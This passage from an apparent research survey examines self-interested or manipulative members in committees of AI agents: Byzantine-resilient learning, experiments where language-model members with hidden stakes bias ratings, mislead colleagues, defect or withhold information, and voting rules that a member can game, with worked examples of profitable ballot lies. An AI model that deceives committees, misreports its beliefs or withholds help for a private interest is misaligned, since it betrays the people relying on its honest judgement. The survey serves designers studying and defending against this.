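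The same defence thus worked against self-interest, faults and sabotage, and the designer did not need to know which was present. As usual with Byzantine guarantees, though, the guarantee no longer applies if too many agents turn selfish, such as two when H is 1.

### Can the honest agents recover the exact average?

Trimming made the honest agents in the example less accurate, and no procedure can always avoid such a loss. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves this by comparing two cases. Suppose four agents have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the first case, the first agent is corrupted and the honest average is 3. In the second, the fourth agent is corrupted and the honest average is 2. If the corrupted agent follows the procedure perfectly in both cases, the second and third agents receive the same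 messages in both and must reach the same estimate, so they are wrong in at least one.

Hairi and colleagues also show that with up to f corrupted agents, no procedure can guarantee leaving out fewer than f of the honest agents' rewards. In the five-agent example, trimming kept three of the four honest rewards, the most any procedure can guarantee.

The corrupted agent in this proof does nothing wrong. The difficulty arises because the designer wants to leave out that agent's reward but doesn't know which agent is corrupted. If the designer instead tried to count every member's true reward, selfish or not, a selfish member could exaggerate its own. Because rewards are private, the others could not tell its report from that of an honest member with unusual rewards.

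Newer algorithms recover the exact result, but only by assuming that every agent is honest. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) considers an attacker who can alter or drop up to F messages in transit at each time step. Each agent passes on the messages it receives, so the same estimate arrives by several routes, and the receiver accepts it only if enough copies match. In simulations with ten agents and one or two corrupted links, the team did as well as it would have without an attack, while teams that relied on trimming did worse. A companion paper, *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026), applies the same idea to another learning method.

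Comparing copies protects a team from tampering, but not from a selfish member that sends the same misleading estimate to everyone. All the copies match, so the others accept it. The comparison still helps against a member that sends different estimates to different neighbours. Lee and Panagou acknowledge that the attack they consider is weaker than one in which the agents themselves may deviate.

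### Learned teams in 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods for training teams of language models avoid the selfish motive by rewarding every agent for the team's result. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains all its agents on one collective reward and gives no individual credit. *s³* (2026) likewise compares whole attempts by the team instead of estimating what each agent contributed. Other developers estimate individual contributions because a team reward gives each agent only a weak signal about its own work. But individual credit gives an agent a reason to look useful even if it isn't helping the team.

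Agents that share a reward gain nothing by beating a teammate, but they can still gain by letting the teammate do the work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes a persistent problem with "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on others, both in older learned teams and in teams built from language models. A shared reward also requires one developer to train every member, so it cannot protect a committee whose members come from different owners.

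Blumenkamp and Prorok's team was retrained only after the selfish agent had learned to exploit it. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a way to prepare a team in advance. In ordinary training, communication often becomes concentrated in a few agents, so an attack on those agents does great damage. The method trains an adversary to find the most important channels, then retrains the team against it so that communication spreads out. This should also reduce the influence of a selfish member that holds a central position. But the adversary learns the most damaging attack, while a selfish member may prefer a lie that leaves the team's work almost intact, as in the coverage tasks.

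The closest language-model counterpart to Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent is the insider that Sun and colleagues trained to prevent agreement. But that insider was rewarded for disruption itself, so the experiment does not show whether a language model trained to get its preferred answer adopted would learn to mislead the others.

Agents may also be able to adapt without any change to their weights. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained self-interested agents with a wide variety of partners. The agents were sequence models, the broad class that includes language models. They learned to work out what kind of partner they had and adjust to it within a single episode. This made them vulnerable to extortion, since a partner could steer them through its own behaviour. But each agent could put the same pressure on the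 other, and training ended in cooperation.

Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent faced no such pressure, because its frozen teammates had never met a partner that misled them and had no way to punish one. Committee members trained with selfish partners might respond within a single debate, for instance by giving less weight to a colleague whose earlier statements proved false. However, the agents that Weis and colleagues studied were all self-interested, and each could affect the others' rewards. A committee member concerned only with the right answer may have no way to threaten a selfish colleague, and may be able to do no more than stop believing that colleague.

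## Do language models on a committee favour a private interest?

Blumenkamp and Prorok retrained an agent on its own reward, which led it to mislead its team. The owner of a language model on a committee can rarely retrain it, but can easily use its prompt to give it a stake in the result. Selfish behaviour is *instructed* if the prompt tells the model to pursue its own gain or gives it a plan for doing so. It is *induced* if the model faces payoffs that favour selfish behaviour but has no instruction to pursue them. It is *spontaneous* if it appears with neither an instruction nor a payoff that favours it. A designer can prevent instructed selfishness by controlling the prompts and induced selfishness by changing the payoffs, but neither step removes spontaneous selfishness.

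### A committee with a favourite candidate

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) gave one member of a committee of five language models a private tie to one of four candidates. The committee compared the candidates in a grant review, a hiring round, a policy choice or the selection of a conference speaker. Each member first rated every candidate in private, from 0 to 20 on each of several criteria. The members then discussed the candidates for two rounds and submitted final ratings.

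Four of the members are neutral, and the same four inexpensive models fill these seats in every run. The fifth has an affiliation that the others don't know about. Six models each filled this seat in 180 runs, for a total of 1,080: GPT-5.5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. (The paper's list of technical model names has GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 instead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so those labels may be wrong.)

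The main measure is the affiliated member's bias, meaning the gap between its rating of its favourite and its ratings of comparable candidates. It comes from the private ratings, before any discussion. Zaman and colleagues varied three things:

- *Framing* has five levels. The prompt forbids manipulation (prohibitive), states a shared goal (pro-social), adds nothing (minimal), makes the member's own success the goal (selfish) or allows misrepresentation (permissive).
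- *Incentive* has three levels. The prompt mentions no reward, promises points if the favourite ranks near the top, or states that the member's performance depends mainly on whether the favourite wins.
- *Difficulty* also has three levels. At low difficulty the favourite can win without manipulation. At medium difficulty it is a medium candidate facing a strong, a medium and a weak one. At high difficulty it is a weak candidate facing two strong ones and a medium one.

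The selfish framing tests instructed selfishness, and the permissive framing comes close to doing so. The minimal framing with an incentive tests induced selfishness. Under the minimal framing without an incentive, only the affiliation could sway the member. Zaman and colleagues average each factor over the other two, so their results do not show how large the bias is in that last case.

### How strongly did the bias respond?

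For each model, Zaman and colleagues calculated a standardised slope, which measures how much the bias changes from one level of a factor to the next. Across the six models, the absolute value of the slope averaged 0.603 for difficulty, 0.327 for framing and 0.181 for incentive. These averages don't show whether the bias rose or fell.

The figure for difficulty seems to suggest that members cheat most when their candidate is weak, but it may show the opposite. In the run that Zaman and colleagues print as an example, the bias score equals the favourite's average rating minus the average for the other three candidates. That gap includes real differences in quality. Suppose an honest member gives strong candidates 16, medium ones 12 and weak ones 8. At medium difficulty its score is

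12 − (16 + 12 + 8)/3 = 0,

and at high difficulty it is

8 − (16 + 16 + 12)/3 = −6.7.

An honest member's score therefore depends heavily on difficulty. A member that always gives its favourite 20 and everyone else 0 scores 20 at every difficulty level, so its slope is zero.

The results for individual models fit this explanation. Claude responded most to difficulty and Gemini least, and Gemini was the only model whose bias came close to the top of the scale. Under the permissive framing, Gemini's bias averaged 19.7 out of 20, because it gave its favourite full marks on every criterion and comparable candidates nothing.

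The slopes for framing and incentive are easier to interpret because each level used the same sets of candidates, so the differences in quality cancel out. Bias was at least twice as large under the permissive framing as under the prohibitive one. However, the models that responded most to the full range of framings, from prohibitive to permissive, tended to respond least to the milder change from pro-social to selfish wording (rank correlation −0.94).

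The experiment never awarded the promised points, so the incentive slope came from wording alone. Zaman and colleagues nevertheless class this incentive as "binding" and conclude that merely stating an incentive in a prompt has no effect. The committee task is evidence against that conclusion.

### Biased ratings and changed decisions

A biased rating harms the committee only if it changes the decision. Zaman and colleagues recorded which candidate won each run but do not report how often the biased member's favourite won. Their example shows that a member can be clearly biased and still not get its favourite chosen.

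In that run, Claude was affiliated with Danl, a blogger with a large following and the weakest of four candidates for a conference keynote. Its prompt had the minimal framing and the strongest incentive. Claude privately gave Danl 62 out of 80 points and Arden, the strongest candidate, 56. Two of the neutral members gave Danl 29 and 34. In the discussion, Claude warned that Arden might withdraw late and asked the others not to undervalue Danl's audience. It assured them that it would not argue for putting Danl first, but its final ratings did put Danl first, with 67 points to Arden's 59.

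After the discussion, the two neutral members raised their ratings of Danl to 41 and 39, and one of them took up the point about Arden's reliability. Danl still finished last, and Arden won. There was no matching run in which Claude had no affiliation, so we can't rule out that some of the change in the ratings would have happened anyway.

Suppose the committee averages its five members' ratings, and each neutral member prefers the rival by L points on the 20-point scale. A member that gives its favourite 20 and the rival 0 can outweigh the other four only if L is below 5, since 4L must be less than 20. Claude's final ratings favoured Danl over Arden by 2 points per criterion, which would be enough only if L were below 0.5. Three of the neutral members preferred Arden by an average of 7.4 points, so even the most extreme ballot would have failed. Such a ballot would succeed in many closer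 contests, unless the voting rule limits the effect of strategic ballots.

A member can also make L smaller by persuading the others. During the discussion, the two neutral members' average preference for Arden over Danl fell from about 10.3 points to 7.5. In a closer contest, a change of that size could decide the result.

### Bargaining and public goods

Zaman and colleagues tested the same six models on other tasks, where different factors mattered most. The slopes are comparable within a row but not between rows, because each task has its own measure.

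| Task | Framing | Incentive | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.603 |
| Bargaining | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.034 |
| Public goods | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.023 |

In the bargaining task, two copies of a model divide 100 tokens. Each has a private value for a token, states a value and receives a share in proportion to what it stated. If one states 90 and the other 10, the first gets 90 tokens. An agent counts as lying if it overstates its value by more than 10 percent. The payoff itself includes an expected penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for misstatement. At 250, lying can never increase an agent's payoff, and five of the models almost stopped doing it, as a selfish member should.

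Llama lied less often than Claude overall, in 9.5 percent of cases compared with 11.9, but it barely responded to the penalty. A low rate of lying therefore does not show that a penalty would deter the lies that remain. Only 6 percent of Claude's lies overstated the value by more than 200 points, compared with 97 percent of GPT-5.5's and all of Gemini's.

In the public-goods task, six agents receive 20 tokens in each of eight rounds and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experiment multiplies the pool by 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8 and divides it equally. The prompt's framing mattered most. Grok contributed everything when the prompt forbade exploitation and kept 96 percent of its tokens when the prompt permitted it. The multiplier made little difference. Even at 1.8, an agent gets back only 1.8/6 = 0.3 tokens for each token it contributes, so a selfish agent does best by contributing nothing,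 unless the others vote to penalise it.

Zaman and colleagues explain these differences by what the agent misrepresents. They argue that framing and incentives matter most when an agent misleads others about its own actions, as in bargaining, and that difficulty matters most when it misrepresents facts, as in the committee. They predicted that framing would matter more than difficulty in a sixth task, sorting a manager's email under pressure to hide complaints, and it did. But the committee result supports their explanation only if the slope for difficulty measures manipulation, and much of that slope may come from honest judgements of quality.

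### Is selfishness a stable trait?

Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how much they manipulated in each of five tasks, which also included a debate and a sales conversation. The same models did not consistently rank high across tasks, as they would if some models were simply more selfish than others. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs of tasks had negative correlations, including −0.60 between the debate and the public-goods task.

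With only six models, a single correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the average is more informative. It fell within about 0.14 of zero, as it typically would if the rankings were unrelated. A strong common trait is therefore unlikely, but a weak one could have gone unnoticed.

The rankings also come only from runs with the permissive framing, so they partly measure how readily each model acts on permission. The debate task measures how far the jurors' beliefs shifted, which depends on a model's skill as well as its willingness to serve a private interest. The correlations might be higher among tasks that tested only that willingness, under neutral prompts.

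Individual models were inconsistent too. Claude hid almost no emails in the sorting task under any framing, but in the committee example it scored the weakest candidate highest. In Malenfant's experiments on paying for information, Fable was generous in one version of the game and rarely helped in another. A model's record in one task is therefore weak evidence about how it will act on a committee. A designer would learn more by testing the model on that committee's own questions, with and without a stake.

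### When the prompt tells a member to be selfish

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, studied agents instructed to be selfish. Four agents share a resource, such as a fishery, for up to 12 rounds. They discuss how much to take and then act. One of them is uncooperative in one of six ways, including greed, deception, threats and panic buying. Before the game, another model writes several round-by-round plans for this agent, discards those that break the rules and picks the highest-scoring one. It revises the plan after every round.

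| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the cooperative groups of the two GPT models always survived all 12 rounds, although the paper's summary states that all cooperative groups did. The Mistral 7B groups collapsed in the first round with or without an uncooperative member, so their failure is not evidence of how selfishness affects a group.

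The greedy agent may not even serve its own interest. Its sample plan takes 25 units a round, while each member of a cooperative GPT group collected 120 units over the whole game. At that rate, the greedy agent would need the resource to last at least five rounds to collect more, and groups with a greedy member collapsed almost at once. Its prompt also included an instruction to exhaust the resource as quickly as possible, which is closer to sabotage than to self-interest.

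Much of the damage came from the planning. System health, a combined score that is 100 for the cooperative GPT groups, was 51.1 when the agent followed a single unchecked plan and 16.1 when it used the full procedure. The experiment shows how much harm a carefully directed member can do, but not how likely a model is to become one. In the published version, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026) add that defences based on language models detected some of the behaviours but largely missed others.

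An instruction to be selfish can also have the opposite effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), Qwen and Grok cooperated substantially more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one, at every payoff size tested. All five models showed the same reversal when the stakes were a tenth of a unit or less. An experimenter who only assigns a selfish persona may therefore not be testing a selfish member.

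### When only the payoffs favour selfishness

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. The prompt gave them the rules and payoffs but did not suggest a goal. Agents running o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed a quarter of their tokens or less in 69 percent of cases. None of the four models without special training in reasoning ever contributed so little. The behaviour of o1-mini is induced selfishness, but reasoning did not always produce it, since o3-mini at its medium reasoning setting never contributed so little either.

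The contrast between the two kinds of model has since disappeared, at least in games played once. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in such games, whether or not they used reasoning. However, the paper describes the models as "instructed with selfish goals", so its result does not separate the effect of the payoffs from that of the prompt. The same models cooperated much more when they could sign contracts that moved payoffs between players, which suggests that they were following their payoffs rather than a fixed preference for defection.

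### Voting for one's own proposal

A vote for one's own proposal can reflect self-interest or an honest judgement that the proposal is best. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), language models proposed legal rules for dilemmas about AI, argued for them and voted on which to adopt. A winning proposal earned its author 10 points, and each member got 5 if the vote was tied. The prompts did not tell the models to be selfish, so any selfish voting would be a response to the points.

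In groups of ten different models, how often a model voted for its own proposal ranged from 3 percent of the time (Gemma 3) to 44 percent (Llama 3). Most models did so 15 to 33 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random voting. In groups of five copies of one model, where the random rate is 20 percent, Llama 2 voted for its own proposal 87 percent of the time and Qwen 3 did so 74 percent. Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity reduces self-voting, but the mixed groups were also twice as large, and they ran each same-model group only once per dilemma.

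The scoring makes these rates hard to interpret. If all five members vote for themselves, each gets 5 points, for a total of 25. If they agree on a winner, only its author scores, and the total is 10. Universal self-voting therefore gives the group its highest total and is best for most members, although the group then adopts no rule. In the mixed groups, a selfish member would usually vote for itself too, since voting for a rival helps it only by forcing a tie or winning a favour in a later round. Most members did not do this, so they were either less selfish than the scoring encouraged or bad at working out how to earn the most points. Llama 3 voted for itself most often but won only one of 120 rounds.

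A member may also vote for its own proposal because it agrees with its own reasoning, since it compares the alternatives using the same judgement that led it to write the proposal. A version without points would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Hota and Jokinen did not include one.

In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four models with no private payoffs proposed answers to difficult science questions and voted on them. GPT-5 voted for its own answer 81.0 percent of the time when the answers carried anonymous labels, and 88.4 percent when they carried the models' names. On its own, GPT-5 answers 84.8 percent of these questions correctly, so it often had good reason to prefer its own answer. Agreement with its own reasoning doesn't explain the 7.4-point increase as well, because the names added no information about the science.

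Names also changed outcomes in this experiment. GPT-5's answer won 40.9 percent of the time with names and 29.8 percent without them, and ties rose from 14.1 to 23.2 percent. The other models may have deferred to GPT-5's name, so its own votes may not explain its whole gain.

A more direct test is to change the author while keeping the quality of the answer similar. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where a judge model had given a worse answer than its rival. They measured how often the judge still preferred its own answer, then replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model. On average, 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference remained after the replacement, so most of it came from the judge's uncertainty on hard questions. Some models did favour themselves, however. Gemma 2 9B's measured preference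 was still 22.9 percent after this correction, down from 43.5 percent.

A committee's designer could use the same method to look for selfish votes, by replacing a member's proposal with one of equal quality from someone else. If the member supports the replacement just as often, its earlier votes do not show that it favours itself.

### Withholding help without a reason

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) comes closest to testing for spontaneous uncooperative behaviour. Ten copies of a model each hold different pieces of information and need pieces from the others to complete their tasks. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, and it keeps its copy. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the group's revenue, so an agent that withholds a piece gains nothing and goes against its instructions.

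OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent as many tasks as a simple program that always requests what it needs and shares what it has. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When every request was answered automatically, o3 reached 95 percent of the program's result, so it could request information and complete tasks. When the requests were automated and o3 had to answer them, it reached 15 percent.

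The same test is less convincing for o3-mini, which fell from 50 percent in the ordinary game to 17 percent with automatic requests. In the ordinary game it answered nearly 95 percent of the requests it received. The automatic requests may have changed its behaviour, perhaps because there were so many. GPT-5-mini is a clearer case of withholding, since it answered only 45 percent of requests in the ordinary game.

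This behaviour does not raise the agent's own payoff, so it is not selfish in that sense. It would be selfish if the agent cared about its lead over the others, and hiding the agents' relative progress did make some models less competitive. It also differs from shirking, where members skip costly checks, because helping was free. Yadav and colleagues found that a small bonus for sharing made the uncooperative models share more. Payment can therefore improve a member's behaviour even when a conflicting payoff did not cause the problem, but a bonus for sending information does not ensure that the information is useful.

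## Can the voting rule remove the gain from lying?

If a committee averages its members' ratings, a member with a favourite option does best by giving it the highest rating and its strongest rival the lowest. Some other aggregation rules remove the reward for exaggerating, but a member may still not report what it believes.

### Mean and median

Suppose five members score a paper from 0 to 10, and four of them honestly report 4, 5, 5 and 6. The fifth believes the paper deserves a 5, but its payoff rises as the result gets closer to 7. The table shows the result for three scores the fifth member could report, first with these honest scores and then with a more divided set.

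| Honest scores | Rule | Fifth reports 5 | Fifth reports 7 | Fifth reports 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 5, 6 | Mean | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 4, 5, 5, 6 | Median | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 9 | Mean | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 2, 4, 7, 9 | Median | 5 | 7 | 7 |

With the first set of scores, the fifth member can raise the mean from 5 to 6 by reporting 10. It cannot move the median, because the middle score is 5 whatever it reports.

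With the second set, the member gets the median it wants, 7, by reporting 7. It has more influence over the median than over the mean, which it could raise by only 1 point. When the number of members is odd, a single member can place the median anywhere between the two middle scores of the others. The median therefore protects a committee well when the honest members nearly agree, but poorly when they are split.

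Small panels are especially vulnerable to a selfish member. If the Agents4Science conference had used medians, a selfish reviewer on a panel with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could have set the median anywhere between those two models' scores. That range would have averaged at least 1.9 points, the gap between the models' average scores.

### Wishes and beliefs

A rule is *strategyproof* if no member can ever gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each member has a favourite result and likes other results less the further they are from it in either direction. The fifth member's favourite is 7. If the median is below 7 when it reports 7, a higher report changes nothing, and a lower one can only lower the median or leave it unchanged. If the median is above 7, the same argument works in reverse.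 Exaggerating can even give the member a worse result. If the other four members honestly report 2, 4, 9 and 9, a report of 7 gives a median of 7, while a report of 10 gives 9.

So the member can do no better than report 7. That report is honest about the result it wants, but the designer asked how good the paper is, and the member believes the answer is 5. Strategyproofness doesn't solve this because it concerns preferences about the result, not beliefs about the paper's quality. Majority rule between two options is also strategyproof, yet a member whose owner holds YES contracts follows its preferences by voting YES against the evidence. To learn what the member believes, the designer has to make it want an accurate result, perhaps by paying for accuracy.

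Language models sometimes report the value they want in this way. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) describes a test in which eight models knew a number and advised a receiver who would act on it. Each model preferred an action somewhat higher than the number justified. By default, the models announced the number plus this bias, like the fifth member turning 5 into 7. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the number, but a committee seldom knows its members' biases, and a median rule does not subtract them.

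### Which rules are strategyproof?

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median rule is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences, according to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023). In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) considered rules in which each member reports only its favourite result. He described every such rule that is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences, treats members alike and is efficient, meaning that no other result would suit some members better and none worse. These rules all take the median of the members' reports and some fixed ballots, which the designer chooses in advance and which must be fewer than the members.

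Fixed ballots let a designer decide how easily the result can move. If the designer adds two ballots of 5 to the five-member committee, the median of the seven ballots is above 5 only if at least four members report more than 5. With honest scores of 2, 4, 7 and 9, the selfish member can no longer move the result from 5. But three honest members who see real merit in a paper can't raise its score above 5 alone either. Two ballots of 0 would instead make the result the second-lowest of the members' scores, which makes it harder for a selfish member to raise the result but easier to lower it.

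Committees with an even number of members often average the two middle scores, which can break the guarantee. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, give the example of two voters whose favourite results are 0 and 1. If both are truthful, the result is 0.5, but the first can get 0 by reporting −1. Adding one fixed ballot makes the total odd and restores the guarantee.

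### Choosing among three or more options

Many committees choose among options that have no natural order, such as grant proposals. Here the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* applies, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It has four conditions:

- The rule always picks exactly one winner.
- Chance plays no part.
- At least three options can win.
- Members may have any ranking of the options as their true preference.

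Under these conditions, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed member's favourite always wins. Every other rule gives some member a reason to lie in at least one situation. This result does not apply to the median, because single-peaked preferences violate the last condition, or to majority rule between two options, because it violates the third.

The *Borda count* illustrates such a lie. With four options, each ballot gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and none to its last. Suppose five members rank proposals A, B, C and D, and the fifth member prefers them in the order B, A, C, D.

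| Ballot | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1: A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 2: A, B, D, C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Member 3: B, A, C, D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 4: C, A, B, D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total with a truthful fifth ballot: B, A, C, D** | **12** | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| **Total with a false fifth ballot: B, C, D, A** | 10 | **11** | 7 | 2 |

The fifth member moves A, the main rival of its favourite, B, from second place to last. A loses 2 points, so B wins by 1 point.

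Using ratings does not remove the gain from lying, because *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) covers all significant voting systems that do not involve chance. Suppose a committee chooses the candidate with the highest median rating. Four members give candidate A ratings of 4, 5, 8 and 9, and candidate B ratings of 5, 6, 7 and 8. A fifth member honestly rates A at 7 and B at 6, so the medians are 7 and 6 and A wins. If that member profits from B's success, it can report 0 for A and 10 for B. The medians become 5 and 7, and B wins. The member again gains by exaggerating, although each median on its own resists exaggeration.

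A designer could use a voting rule that involves chance, but few such rules are strategyproof. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, describe a later theorem of Gibbard's showing that any strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over simpler rules, in each of which either at most one member's vote counts or at most two options can win. A committee could pick a member at random and adopt its favourite, but it would then be right only as often as its average member. For the nine-voter committee, accuracy would fall from 98 to 80 percent. A committee could also pick two options at random and hold a majority vote between them, but with four options, the best one would be left out of the vote half the time.

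### Scores on several criteria

Committees often rate several criteria at once, such as a paper's novelty and clarity. Each member's report is then a point in a space with one dimension per criterion. A common way to combine the points is the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. In effect, each member pulls the result towards its own report with the same force, however far away that report is, which limits how much a member can achieve by exaggerating. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that if there is no limit on the reports, a single voter can move an average anywhere, but even a colluding minority cannot do this to the geometric median.

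The geometric median is still not strategyproof in two or more dimensions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure a voter's gain from lying by comparing two distances between the result and the voter's target: the distance when the voter tells the truth and the distance after the voter's best lie. They call a rule α-strategyproof if the first distance is never more than 1 + α times the second. In a simple example with three voters, the ratio of the first distance to the second is nearly 1.15. Their first theorem is that no α works for every case, so the ratio has no upper limit. The largest gains require the liar's target to be in a very precise position, which they take as a sign that strong incentives to lie will be unusual in practice.

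Their second theorem does give a limit, but only for very large groups, so it gives no guarantee for a panel of five language models. It assumes that the other voters' reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. As the number of voters grows, α approaches a value that depends on how unevenly the reports spread. If they spread equally in all directions, the value is zero. If voters disagree much more about novelty than about clarity, a voter can gain by exaggerating its position on novelty and understating its position on clarity. When everyone does this, the reports spread even more unevenly and the incentive grows.

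For most scoring panels, taking a separate median for each criterion is safer. This is strategyproof for a single member if its preferences about one criterion do not depend on the result for another. But the separate medians can combine into a result that makes no sense. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of three voters who each want to spend a whole budget on a different project. Two of the three assign nothing to any given project, so every median is zero and no project gets any money. The geometric median would give each project a third of the budget.

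### A benchmark for strategic ballots

A rule that rewards lying does damage only if members find the lies that help them and choose to use them. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether language models can do this. A model receives its true ranking of three to five options, the ballots of the four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, then submits a ballot. A program tries every ballot the model could have cast, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approved options, and finds all those that elect an option the model ranks above the one that wins if it votes truthfully, so no human has to judge whether the model's explanation sounds strategic.

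One of their examples uses *plurality*, in which only first choices count. The model prefers c to b and b to a. Of the other two voters, one votes for a and the other for b. A truthful vote for c creates a three-way tie, which the tie-breaking order awards to a, the model's last choice. If the model votes for b instead, b wins.

The benchmark has 600 elections, and a model can gain by lying in exactly half of them. The other half test whether a model lies when it has nothing to gain. Besides plurality and Borda, the benchmark covers approval voting, in which members approve as many options as they like; instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices; and Copeland's rule, which compares every pair of options by majority vote.

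Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues planned to test four model configurations but named no models and reported no success rates for any. They give only reference points, such as how often a random ballot would be a profitable lie in the elections where one exists:

| Rule | Random ballots that succeed |
|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Approval | 18.7% |
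| Borda | 12.8% |
| All rules | 22.0% |

A model that found a profitable ballot 22 percent of the time would therefore be no better than chance. Borda may still be unsafe despite its low figure. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate and instant-runoff comparatively hard, the reverse of the order for random ballots. Profitable lies under Borda may be rare but follow an easily learned pattern, such as putting the main rival last.

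The benchmark's four prompts tell the model to vote sincerely, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honesty matters, or to work out the best ballot as an expert. None gives the model only its preferences and lets it decide how to vote. The results will show how well models follow instructions and work out how to lie on a ballot, but not whether they would lie without being asked.

### Do models lie when the rule rewards it?

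Evidence on actual behaviour comes from matching, where a procedure pairs job seekers with companies, or students with schools, according to their rankings. Each agent cares about its own partner instead of a common decision, but it still chooses between a true ranking and a false one. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, gave this choice to GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each of 100 runs per setting, five agents who knew everyone's preferences ranked five possible partners.

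Under the *Boston* procedure, each acceptance is final. A student who lists a popular school first and is rejected may find the second choice already full, so it can be better to list a safer school first. *Deferred acceptance* removes this risk and is strategyproof for the applicants. Schools hold applicants only provisionally and drop them if better ones apply later, so a failed first application does not hurt a student's chances elsewhere.

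The models mostly responded as the theory predicts. They often misreported under Boston, and misreporting often got them a better partner. For two sets of preferences, Hoshino and colleagues compared the models with people in an earlier experiment. Under deferred acceptance, the models were truthful 95 percent of the time and the people about 55 percent. Under another strategyproof procedure, in which agents choose in random order, the models were truthful 99 to 100 percent of the time.

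The models did less well with complicated procedures. *Top trading cycles* is also strategyproof, but it works through chains of exchanged priorities, and Gemini's truth-telling rates under it were mostly between 70 and 90 percent. Under a modified version of deferred acceptance that sometimes rewards lying, the models told the truth 87 percent of the time. Many of their lies left them with a worse partner, so being unable to find a profitable lie did not keep them honest.

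The difference between models was even sharper in a strategyproof auction. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 trials with each of two models. One model always bid exactly what the item was worth to it, while the other did so in only 3.3 percent of trials, although its bids were close. The item still went to the bidder that valued it most in every trial.

### Does failing to find the lie protect a committee?

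Even if current models are bad at exploiting a manipulable rule, that gives small committees little protection, because finding the lie takes very little skill. Conitzer and Walsh describe a simple method that works for one voter under Borda and Copeland. The voter puts its favourite first, then fills each following place with any remaining option that still leaves the favourite winning. In the Borda example, A cannot go second because it would win with 12 points, but C can. Putting A third would make it tie with B, so D goes there and A goes last, which gives the false ballot from the table.

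Finding the best lie under instant-runoff voting is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of options grows. Conitzer and Walsh warn that this difficulty may give a false sense of security, since hard cases can be rare. With four options there are only 24 rankings, so a model or owner that can run code can try them all instead of reasoning about the rule.

The liar does need a good idea of how the others will vote. Hiding ballots until the deadline makes a lie riskier, because putting A last could help elect C or D. But a debate before the vote reveals much about how members will vote, and a member that has sat on the same panel for hundreds of decisions can estimate the rest. Holliday and colleagues' networks learned to manipulate without seeing every ballot.

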